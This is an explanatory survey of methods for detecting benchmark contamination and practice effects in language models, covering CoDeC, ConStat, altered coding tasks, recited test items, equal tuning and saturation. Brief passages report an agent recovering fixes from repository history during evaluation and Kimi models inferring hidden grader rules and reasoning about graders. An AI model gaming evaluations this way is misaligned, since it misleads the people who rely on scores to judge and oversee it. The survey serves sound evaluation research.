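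For each item x in a dataset, a program measures the average log-probability of its tokens twice, first on its own and then with another random item from the dataset in front of it. The change is

Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If the extra item lowers the model's confidence on 850 items out of 1,000, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as ambiguous. They assume that when a model has trained on a dataset, an extra item teaches it nothing new about that dataset and disrupts its recall of memorised text.

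On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, many of them very different from one another, so they cannot be compared with the survey's figures for single texts.

CoDeC might be able to detect practice, since a model could learn what a dataset looks like from other items of the same kind. In one experiment that supports this, Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on MMLU questions, and its CoDeC score was high even on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on related question-and-answer datasets raised the CoDeC score on MMLU only modestly, so CoDeC seems to respond much more to the style of a particular benchmark than to the task in general.

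The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models point the other way. Alibaba deliberately trained them on GSM8K's training set, but left out questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. The models are therefore close to the case that matters here, with thousands of similar problems in training and few or no test items. These are the CoDeC scores for the base models:

| Model | GSM8K training set | GSM8K test set |
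|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45% | 11% |

Zawalski and colleagues take the contrast between the training and test sets as confirmation that CoDeC works and that a simple overlap filter can be effective. That is reasonable for leaked items, but all four models had been trained on GSM8K problems, and the test set still looks entirely clean by CoDeC's thresholds. For the largest model, even the training set would be classed as clean. The researchers found that larger models tend to have lower scores, and think this is because larger models rely less on memorisation.

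The MMLU experiment may have given a different result because the model trained on MMLU questions just before the test, whereas GSM8K made up a tiny part of Qwen2.5's training data. Another possible reason is that CoDeC measures how well a model predicts the text of a question, and a model may get much better at solving word problems without getting better at predicting what the next one will be about.

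OLMo 2 had also trained on GSM8K's training set, but the results were almost reversed. Zarzecki and colleagues found that CoDeC flagged the test set for the 1B and 7B models and gave an inconclusive result for the 13B model, but it flagged the training set only for the 1B model. CoDeC is therefore a partial exception among these methods, because it can sometimes detect training on a benchmark's training split, though a low score does not rule out such training.

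CoDeC also needs token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that checks only whether the extra items change the model's top guess for selected tokens. On open base models it did almost as well as CoDeC, with an AUC of 0.952 against 0.961. On five models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, it gave no clear result. The two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text, and the other three scored about the same on older public datasets as on material from 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the method to lose sensitivity as models improve, because a model that already predicts most tokens correctly leaves few for the context to change. These results support the recommendation in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) to report "no contamination detected" as a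 result limited by the method and the available access, not as evidence of a clean corpus.

### ConStat's definition and test statistic

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect on scores instead of its cause. They call a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar test would predict, whatever the reason. They chose this definition partly because web-scale training data probably contain examples of almost every task, which makes it hard to say when a task is unseen.

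The similar test, or reference benchmark, can take three forms:

- Reworded items: the original problems in different words. A model that does worse on these has memorised the wording. The paper calls this syntax-specific contamination.
- New items from the same distribution: in practice, a language model writes them, with original items as examples. A model that does worse on these knows the particular problems. This is sample-specific contamination.
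- Another benchmark for the same task: for GSM8K, the researchers used MathQA. A model that does worse here has benchmark-specific contamination, which they consider the least severe form.

A model may also do worse on the reference benchmark simply because it is harder. To correct for this, ConStat uses a group of reference models:

1. Test the reference models on both benchmarks.
2. Sort their scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest.
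3. Fit a smooth curve, H, through the pairs. H takes a score on the reference benchmark and gives the score at the same rank on the original.
4. Test the suspect model on both benchmarks and compare its original score with the one H predicts.

The estimated effect of contamination is

δ̂ = S(original) − H(S(reference))

where S is the suspect model's score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model gets 72%, so δ̂ is 35 points. To find out whether chance could explain such a gap, ConStat repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the test items and the reference models. The spread of the results gives a p-value, which is 0.01% in this illustration.

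### Three invented models

Suppose five reference models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on a benchmark of school mathematics. They get the same scores on reworded items. On new items, which are slightly harder, they score 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75. On another school mathematics benchmark with a different format, they score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If straight lines join the paired scores, a score of x leads to these predictions for the original benchmark:

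- x, if it comes from the reworded items
- x + 5, if it comes from the new items
- 1.5x + 5, if it comes from the other benchmark

A hypothetical model scores 50 on the original benchmark, and three copies of it then receive different training. Copy A memorises the test items, copy B practises thousands of problems in the benchmark's style, and copy C practises school mathematics in every common format. After training, each copy scores 80 on the original benchmark.

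| Model | Original | Reworded | New items | Other benchmark | δ̂, reworded | δ̂, new items | δ̂, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 50 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: memorised the items | 80 | 55 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| B: learned the style | 80 | 80 | 75 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| C: learned the task in every format | 80 | 80 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

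All three comparisons expose A. If A had trained on reworded copies of the items, it might also do well on other rewordings, leaving only the new items and the other benchmark to expose it. B does well on anything in the benchmark's style, so only the other benchmark shows a gap. B scores 32 there, which predicts 1.5 × 32 + 5 = 53 on the original, 27 points below its actual score. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation.

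C also gained 30 points on the original benchmark, but its gains elsewhere are just as large after the curve corrects for difficulty. ConStat detects only uneven gains, so it gives C the same three zeros as the model before its extra training. Methods that look for memorised text would not flag C either, because it was not trained on any test item or the benchmark file. CoDeC might flag B if the training was intense enough, but it is less likely to flag C, because C's training did not concentrate on the style of one dataset.

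C is clean by Dekoninck and colleagues' definition, since its score of 80 is a good guide to how it will do on other school mathematics. But someone who reads its score and the original model's as zero-shot results will think C is much better at tasks it has not practised, which the table does not support.

### ConStat on real models

To validate the method, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark at a time, using GSM8K, ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. They trained some models on the original items and others on reworded ones, and excluded nine of the 70 models because their training had ended badly. They used 20 reference models for the curve, including Llama 3 and Phi-3, and added a hypothetical model that guesses at random.

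The comparison with reworded items detected 89% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording, and the comparison with new items detected 98% of all 61 models. The best alternative method detected 85% and 71%, respectively, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on items they knew to be clean. ConStat's estimates of the effect closely matched the actual gap between the trained and untrained halves (r² = 0.94).

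Comparison with new items can detect contamination that comparison with reworded items misses. One Llama 2 model that had trained on reworded GSM8K problems had an actual advantage of about 50 points on the problems it had trained on. The comparison with reworded items gave a δ̂ of −6.8 and no sign of contamination, while the comparison with new items gave 55.7.

All the models in this experiment resemble copy A, because each had trained on the test items or on rewordings of them. None had trained only on similar problems, and the experiment left out the comparison with other benchmarks, so it provides no evidence on how reliably ConStat would catch copy B.

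The researchers then tested popular models. None of the reference models did significantly worse on reworded items, but some did on new ones. The estimated effect was 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, 6.6 for Llama 3 70B on ARC and 6.5 for Yi 34B on HellaSwag. For the three 7B models at the top of the Hugging Face leaderboard in May 2024, the estimated effect on GSM8K was 7 to 8 points when measured with new items and about 30 points when measured with MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could be the cause, because the leaderboard listed thousands of models and developers often chose settings by benchmark score. Selection of this kind can raise a model's ranking even if the model never trained on test items.

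Stable LM 2 looks most like copy B. The instruction-tuned 1.6B model showed no significant effect on GSM8K with new items but an effect of 27.8 points with MathQA. Its instruction tuning relied heavily on MetaMathQA, so practice in GSM8K's style is a plausible explanation. But the base model already showed an effect of 16.6 points before that tuning.

The difference in format may explain part of both effects. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA, as the researchers ran it, required an immediate multiple-choice answer. They suspect this is why Phi-2, a small model trained to reason in steps, showed an effect of 36.4 points. A large effect with another benchmark can therefore mean that a model has practised only one benchmark's style, or that it can solve the problems but not in the other format. In either case, practice at multiple choice would shrink the effect and make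 the model look more like copy C.

ConStat's results also depend on what the reference models have practised. If all five reference models in the invented example had trained as copy B did, their scores on the original benchmark would all be high relative to their scores on the other one. The curve would then predict about 80 for B, and B's δ̂ would be close to zero. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures contamination only relative to the reference models. They reduce the problem by testing each reference model against the rest, which can identify a single model with an unusual advantage but not practice that all the reference models share.

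## Coding agents on altered versions of familiar tasks

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading and editing files and running commands until it treats the job as finished. A tester can change the requirements of a task the agent may know, instead of writing new items as ConStat does. In autumn 2026, two strong agents lost 13 and 16 points on tasks altered this way. The losses are too large to be chance, but they are better evidence that the agents knew those particular tasks than that they had practised similar ones.

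### Repository, instruction and hidden tests

A coding task usually consists of a repository (a project's folder of code), an instruction describing a change to it, and hidden test programs that check the result after the agent has finished. In SWE-bench, an older benchmark built from real bug reports, the agent gets the code as it was before the fix and the text of the report. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes two sets of tests, one that fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug, and one that already passes and should still pass afterwards.

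A program called a harness connects the model to the computer. It supplies the instruction and the tools, runs the model's commands and enforces limits on time and length. Marie (2026) argues in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that a score belongs to the model and the harness together. In one case he cites, researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

Tasks taken from real projects leak easily because the fix, its tests and the discussion around it are all public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests and leakage into training data. An agent can also find the answer during the evaluation if the repository's history still contains the fix. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from the history in 25% of the attempts Shi's team examined, while the GPT models never did.

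### From DeepSWE to MaxxBench

DeepSWE is a benchmark from Datacurve, a company that sells training data. It has 113 tasks across 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. Engineers, many of them maintainers of the projects, wrote the tasks from scratch. Epoch AI notes that the solutions were never merged into the public projects, which limits the chance that a model trained on them by accident.

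The instructions average 2,158 characters and the reference solutions 668 lines of code. The tests check only what the finished program does. For instance, if the instruction is to support two ways of calling a function, the tests call it both ways, regardless of what any helper functions are named. Version 1.1 also removes the later history from each repository and runs the tests in a separate environment that the agent cannot alter.

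Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench in October 2026. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they built it by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updating the reference solutions and tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames, so an agent that saves its output as `Report.csv` might pass the original tests but fail the new ones. Lo and Lo found that such small changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

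*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison in November with two models, running both versions of each task in the same harness:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Each figure is the share of attempts that passed, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than attempts at different tasks. Even if they added none, the standard error of each drop would be only about 6 or 7 points, and using the same 89 tasks in both versions makes it smaller. The drops are therefore probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between them is too small to show that Kimi is more affected than DeepSeek.

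### Are the altered tasks simply harder?

An added requirement gives an agent another way to fail. Suppose an agent passes a fraction p of the original tasks, and each altered task adds a condition that the agent meets a fraction q of the time when the rest of its solution is correct. Its new score is p × q. DeepSeek's score on the altered tasks was 82% of its original score, and Kimi's was 81%, so a q of about 0.82 would produce both drops even if neither model had seen a DeepSWE task before.

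That value of q is plausible. Shi reports that in his team's trials, Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in roughly two out of three attempts. A lowercase filename is easy to implement but also easy to overlook in a task that takes hundreds of lines of code. The altered tests may also contain mistakes, which would lower all models' scores.

To separate difficulty from familiarity, the researchers could use a control. They could run a model that predates DeepSWE on both versions, or have engineers attempt both, as Ranaldi and colleagues did when they asked people who knew SQL to compare Spider with Termite. If the control's score fell by a similar proportion, difficulty alone could explain the drops. Both models' scores fell in the November replication, which had neither control.

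A model that scores as well on the altered tasks as on the originals would show that the alterations are manageable. But uneven drops would not prove that the models with the largest drops had overfitted. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on an older coding benchmark and a deliberately harder successor, whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code.

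| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |

The two leaders kept about four fifths of their scores, while SWE-2 lost more than half of its score and fell from third place to last. Some of these models may have trained on tasks like those in version 1.1. But larger tasks could also reveal differences between models that scored similarly on an easier test, and the scores cannot show which happened.

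Results on another new benchmark are just as hard to interpret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to large codebases, with 76 of the tasks kept private. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 32% and 34%, well below Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.5%. The order is reversed on DeepSWE, where DeepSeek scored 75.8% on the 89 shared tasks and Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% in the figures Marie collected from launch announcements.

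Greater difficulty alone should not reverse the ranking of two models, but unequal practice on DeepSWE-like tasks or a difference in harness could. The 8.4-point gap between the two models on DeepSWE is smaller than the 10.7 points that a better harness once added to GPT-4 Turbo. Pigott also chose the tasks because they were hard for current leading models, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others.

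### Similar practice or leaked tasks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes three practices:

| | Benchmarking | Benchmaxxing | Benchleaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the benchmark | The developer tests the model on held-out items | The developer optimises towards the benchmark | Test items enter the training data |
| Test items in training | None | None, but similar data | Questions, reference answers or hidden tests |
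| Typical evidence | Scores hold up on new or altered items | High scores do not carry over to new or altered items | The model reproduces test items that are not in its prompt |

Practice on similar tasks should also help with the altered versions, so the paper's interpretation of the drops on MaxxBench as a sign of benchmaxxing is doubtful.

In the earlier notation, a model's score on the original tasks is p + b + r, with p for its unpractised score, b for practice and r for having seen these particular tasks. On the altered tasks, only part of r may still be useful, say r′, and the changes may cost d points in added difficulty. The drop is then

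(p + b + r) − (p + b + r′ − d) = (r − r′) + d

The gain from practice, b, cancels out. An agent with thousands of hours of practice on DeepSWE-style tasks could score high on both versions and show no drop. A large drop means that the altered tasks are harder, the agent had learned something specific to the originals, or both.

This assumes that practice helps equally on both versions, which might not be true if the practice was very narrow. For example, a developer could generate hundreds of close variants of the same tasks in the same repositories, and a model trained on them might learn habits that the altered requirements contradict. Such variants would be semantic duplicates of the test items, and training on them is close to training on the items themselves.

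The original tasks could also have leaked after their release, even if they were written from scratch. The resources listed with Shi's talk include the tasks and their reference solutions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, months after DeepSWE, so copies could have reached its training data. A memorised solution would pass the original tests and fail the altered ones wherever the requirements differ, which is the pattern the paper attributes to benchmaxxing.

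ConStat's method, applied here by comparing a model's performance on DeepSWE with its performance on new tasks in the same style, would help to distinguish memorised solutions from practice in the style, because it detects only memorised solutions. A tester could also check whether the model knows the hidden tests, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did for a different benchmark.

### Hidden rules on Terminal-Bench

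Terminal-Bench 4.0 updates the command-line benchmark by repairing some tasks, removing those that had become too easy and adjusting the time and memory limits. Its hidden tests sometimes enforce rules that the task instructions don't state. An agent that mentions such a rule must have guessed it, found it in the files or learned it in training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published on 3 November 2026, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, and K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. Guessing cannot easily explain that result, because an agent that was only guessing should have dropped the rule when it read the file.

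The November paper repeated the search for hidden rules in two settings. In the first, the agent worked on each task once as normal, and a judge model checked whether the agent stated a hidden rule that was in neither the instruction nor anything it had read so far. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it began to list its instructions, and the judge checked the list for hidden rules.

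| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal solving | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 tasks (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 tasks (9.1%) |

If the two models were equally likely to state a hidden rule, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. The second comparison is much more lopsided, but a model that has to list instructions may invent plausible ones, and some of these will match the hidden tests by luck.

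One of the paper's examples is open to this objection. In a task to harmonise a tune in four parts in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allow for each voice, though the instruction gives no ranges. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges, so a model trained on them might guess these. A second example, from normal solving, is harder to dismiss. In a calculation about radioactivity in food, the model considered a further correction, decided that its instructions prohibited it and left it out despite doubts about the physics. The instructions did not prohibit it, and the hidden test accepted the answer.

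Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Since the two models share a base, the extra hidden rules probably came from post-training. If the developer had used Terminal-Bench tasks as practice environments, the model could have learned the rules from the grader's rewards alone. The text of the tests would then never appear in the training data, and a search for overlapping text would find nothing. There is no public evidence that this happened.

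Another possibility is that the extra training made K3.1 Pro better at guessing what graders want. K3 already had this habit. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 attempts at biology tasks in which K3 often reasoned about a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its effort working out what the test's writer intended. A model trained to think this way might infer many hidden rules. It could learn to do so from practice on graded tasks in general, without a leak. This explanation fits the vocal ranges well, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept following a rule that the edited file contradicted.

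### Recited test items

The evidence of leakage is clearest for base models, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested on 20 benchmarks:

1. The researchers gave the model a few solved examples and then one test question.
2. They switched off the signals that normally end an answer, so the model kept writing after it had answered.
3. They compared this extra text with all the other questions in the test set.
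4. They counted a question as leaked only if the model had written the whole question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Only differences in spacing and capital letters were allowed.

The prompt contains no part of the questions the model writes out, unlike the prompt in a completion test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, often in the order of the test file, and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of them. It also recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and 80.1% of GSM8K.

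The method can produce false positives when one question reveals another. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. All four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including two that recited little else. The researchers do not count these matches as evidence of a leak.

### The Anti-Hack score

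To measure how much a score depends on leaked items, the researchers recalculated it with every recited item marked wrong. For a benchmark with n items, this Anti-Hack score is

H = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ · (1 − lᵢ)

where sᵢ is the model's score on item i, and lᵢ is 1 if the model recited that item and 0 if it did not. The table gives the results for the four base models.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | Average over 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
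|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the Anti-Hack score is a very conservative lower bound, because it gives no credit for recited problems that the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems and solved the other six, so its score drops from 100 to 3.66.

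A fairer estimate uses only the items a model did not recite. The published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the GSM8K problems it hadn't recited, close to its overall score of 91.2% and slightly above DeepSeek's overall 84.2%. On GPQA, ERNIE correctly answered about 50% of the questions it hadn't recited and 76% of those it had, while DeepSeek, which recited none, scored 51%. If the recited questions were no easier than the rest, ERNIE's lead on GPQA came from the leak, but much of its GSM8K score did not. The estimates for ERNIE may still be too high, since a model can train on a question without reciting it later.

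The Anti-Hack score also depends on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions but matched the full reference solution for only 6.1% of the problems, so its score on that benchmark is 78.66. Its score on HumanEval is 3.66, although it reproduced almost the same share of descriptions there.

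This adjustment does not affect a model that has trained only on similar tasks, because it has no test items to recite. Every lᵢ is 0, so H equals the original score. In the invented example for ConStat, copy A memorised the items and copy B learned the style, and both rose from 50 to 80. If A recites every item, its Anti-Hack score is 0, while B keeps all 80 points, including the 30 it gained from practice.

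The same limit applies to the paper's conclusion about DeepSeek and Hy3. Their losses of only 1.5 and 1.3 points support the claim that these two models' scores depend little on items they can recite. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that strong results "do not require familiarity with the test", because both models could have practised every task in the 20 benchmarks and lost no more.

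## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

The Anti-Hack score marks recited items wrong but lets a model keep every point it gained from practice. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) instead tried to make practice equal by tuning each model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. Model rankings then became much more consistent across benchmarks, which suggests that unequal practice had caused much of the earlier inconsistency. But this kind of comparison doesn't measure how a model would perform on a task it has not practised.

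### Tuning 61 models for 24 benchmarks

Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt had already used equal tuning in the 56-model study to compare older models with newer ones. This time they wanted to know whether different benchmarks rank models similarly, so they needed many benchmarks with enough training data.

The researchers started from a widely used software package for testing language models and kept the 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. In nine of these, the model writes out its answer. The researchers kept only two of the nine, GSM8K and NQ-Open (a set of factual questions), because such tests are slow to run and too hard for small models. In the other 28, a program compares the probabilities of a few possible answers. The researchers dropped six of those because of anomalies during tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The final 24 include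 RTE, SST-2, ARC and HellaSwag.

The 61 models, some base and some instruction-tuned, come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Yi, Pythia and GPT-2 families and have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. For each of 24 benchmarks, the researchers trained every model for five passes over the same set of up to 50,000 examples. They tried three learning rates each time and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which left 1,464 tuned models.

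The prompts in the final test contained no solved examples, so the test counted as zero-shot under the GPT-3 definition, even for a model that had just been trained on 50,000 solved examples.

### How far two rankings agree

Suppose two benchmarks rank four models. One puts them in the order W, X, Y, Z and the other in the order X, W, Z, Y. Four models make six pairs. Both benchmarks put W and X above Y and Z, so they agree on four pairs. They disagree about W against X and about Y against Z. Kendall's τ (tau) is

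τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

which here is (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If tuning moved Y above Z on the second benchmark, τ would rise to (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

The 24 benchmarks make 276 pairs. The average τ was 0.52 without tuning and 0.76 after it, and agreement improved in 274 of the 276 pairs. Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs. If we ignore ties, giving every model the same tuning cut the number of model pairs that two typical benchmarks put in opposite orders by about half, from about 440 to about 220.

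NQ-Open changed the most. Its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Qwen1.5 14B ranked 50th on it before tuning, one place below a 335-million-parameter GPT-2 model from 2019, and 14th after tuning. Qwen is very unlikely to have learned fewer facts than GPT-2, so it probably lost most of its points because of how it answered. A few solved examples in the prompt might have fixed some of this without tuning.

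Agreement between benchmarks of the same kind also rose. The average τ increased from 0.54 to 0.75 among the nine tests of language understanding, and from 0.55 to 0.84 between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. ConStat had found large gaps between some models' results on these two, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspected that the difference in format was part of the cause. The rise in agreement fits that explanation, but it comes from a single pair of benchmarks.

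### One factor behind the scores

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds one number per model that, multiplied by a weight for each benchmark, reproduces as much of the variation in the table as possible. If one general strength determined every score, that number would explain all the variation.

Before tuning, the first factor explained 70% of the variance and the second explained 13%. After tuning, they explained 86% and 7%. For the 26 Qwen models alone, the first factor's share rose from 74% to 93%. Models pretrained with more compute score higher on the first factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the extra variation before tuning came from differences in how much each model had trained on particular tasks.

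These figures are higher than they would be for most practical choices because the models vary so much in size. They range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. Somebody choosing between three recent models of similar size should expect less agreement than 0.76. The size range cannot explain the improvement from 0.52 to 0.76, though, because both figures come from the same models.

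A more serious worry is that tuning might create the agreement, because some models may respond better to this particular recipe and therefore rise on every benchmark. The researchers checked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Before any tuning, they ranked the models by their perplexity on articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. These rankings agreed with the base models' benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. This is good evidence that tuning brought out differences that already existed.

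The check worked much less well for instruction-tuned models, where the average τ was 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity is a poor guide to what these models could learn.

### What equal tuning leaves in the score

Equal tuning doesn't remove the effect of leaked test items. Suppose that without practice model P would score 40 and model Q 45. Q has had no practice, but P has had some, which raises its score to 55. If tuning brings each model's gain from practice up to 20 points, Q leads by 65 to 60. But if P has also memorised test items worth 10 points, P still leads after tuning, by 70 to 65. A tester would therefore need to check for leaks as well as tune the models equally.

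The example also assumes that tuning gives both models the full benefit of practice. In the 56-model study, scores on GSM8K were still changing considerably between 64,000 and 320,000 training examples, but Zhang and colleagues tuned each model on at most 50,000 examples per benchmark. On mathematics, a model with more practice in pretraining may therefore have kept some of its lead. Zhang and colleagues mention incomplete tuning and random error in the scores as possible reasons why the rankings still don't fully agree.

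The choice of benchmarks somewhat favours the method because it excludes tests without a training set, most tests with written answers, and tests on which tuning often failed to help. The results are strongest for short questions with a fixed set of answers and may not carry over to long mathematical proofs or agent tasks. None of the models is close in size or ability to the leading systems of 2026.

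Testing those systems this way would be difficult because the tester needs to change a model's weights, and some companies do not easily allow this for their commercial models. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the companies' fault. They also note that many newer benchmarks have no training data, and recommend that future ones include some. This data would help testers who tune every model, but it would also give developers more to train on, which would make scores measured without the testers' tuning harder to compare.

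The compute needed for tuning is less of an obstacle than the number of tuned models suggests, because a tester needs fewer benchmarks if rankings agree across them after tuning. For base models, perplexity on fresh text might be enough for a rough ranking without tuning.

The tuned score also describes a version of the model that people may never use. Zhang, the study's first author, explains in the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while tuned rankings show which one adapts best to new data. A law firm that plans to train a model on its own contracts needs the tuned ranking, but a firm that will use a chatbot as sold needs the ordinary score, including whatever the chatbot gained from practice.

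An essay by the Stanford AIMS Lab draws a related distinction between using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to rank models correctly, and as a certificate, which has to measure their level of performance correctly. Equal tuning improves the ranking. But because tuning changes the model, the resulting score does not certify that the model on sale answers 80% of school mathematics problems correctly.

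### Other remedies

Most other remedies were designed for leaked test items, and several of them do nothing about practice on the task.

| Remedy | Effect on leaked test items | Effect on task practice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning before the test | Leaves their effect in the score | Makes practice more equal across models |
| Cloze scoring | Leaves most of their effect in the score | Removes the benefit of practice with lettered options, but not of other practice |
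| Control benchmarks | Can reveal them, because memorised answers do not carry over | Can reveal practice in one benchmark's style, but not practice in every style |
| Refreshed items | Removes their effect until the new items leak | None, if the new items are of the same kind |
| Secret test sets | Prevents leaks as long as the items stay secret | None |

Cloze scoring needs the fewest resources of these methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend it for multiple-choice benchmarks meant to measure knowledge, particularly when researchers want to predict large models' scores from small ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language model benchmarks, supports this with its general advice to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". A chemistry test, for example, should not also measure whether a model can match answers to letters. But cloze scoring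 cannot remove the benefit of practice at solving chemistry problems, and it doesn't suit models that reason before they answer.

A control benchmark has to be easy enough to show real progress, and one of those used on Olmo 3 may have been too hard.

Refreshing a benchmark's questions, as MathArena does each month, is a good defence against leaks. But a model that has practised research-level mathematics extensively will do well on next month's questions too. To test models on tasks they haven't practised, the benchmark's designers would have to invent new kinds of task, not just new questions. That is much more work, and developers could start training on a new kind of task as soon as it became known.

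### Do secret test sets last longer?

A secret test set has the same limitation, because developers who know the format and general subject can generate similar problems and train on them, as contestants did for ARC Prize's fully private puzzles. So we should expect secrecy to slow the rise in scores less than it would if leaks were the main problem.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, are the usual source for the claim that private benchmarks wear out as fast as public ones. They examined 60 benchmarks, 56 of them public and four private, and asked whether each could still distinguish the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart. Their measure is

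R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of the difference)

S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the differences between the top five scores are small enough to be due to chance, and close to 0 when the scores are clearly different. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with S at or above 0.7. The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that keeping a benchmark private does not by itself prevent saturation.

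The study compares top scores at one moment, not how long each benchmark took to become saturated, so it does not show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones. It also includes only four private benchmarks, too few for a simple count to establish a benefit of secrecy at the usual 5% level, even if none of the four had been saturated. If private benchmarks were as likely to be saturated as the sample as a whole, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 7% of the time (31/60 to the fourth power).

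The measure is sensitive to how it accounts for the number of questions in a test. Larger tests have smaller standard errors, and a few benchmarks in the sample are very large, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%. S is 0.94 with the square root, which they class as very high saturation, but 0.13 with the full number, which they class as low. They report that switching to the full number left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

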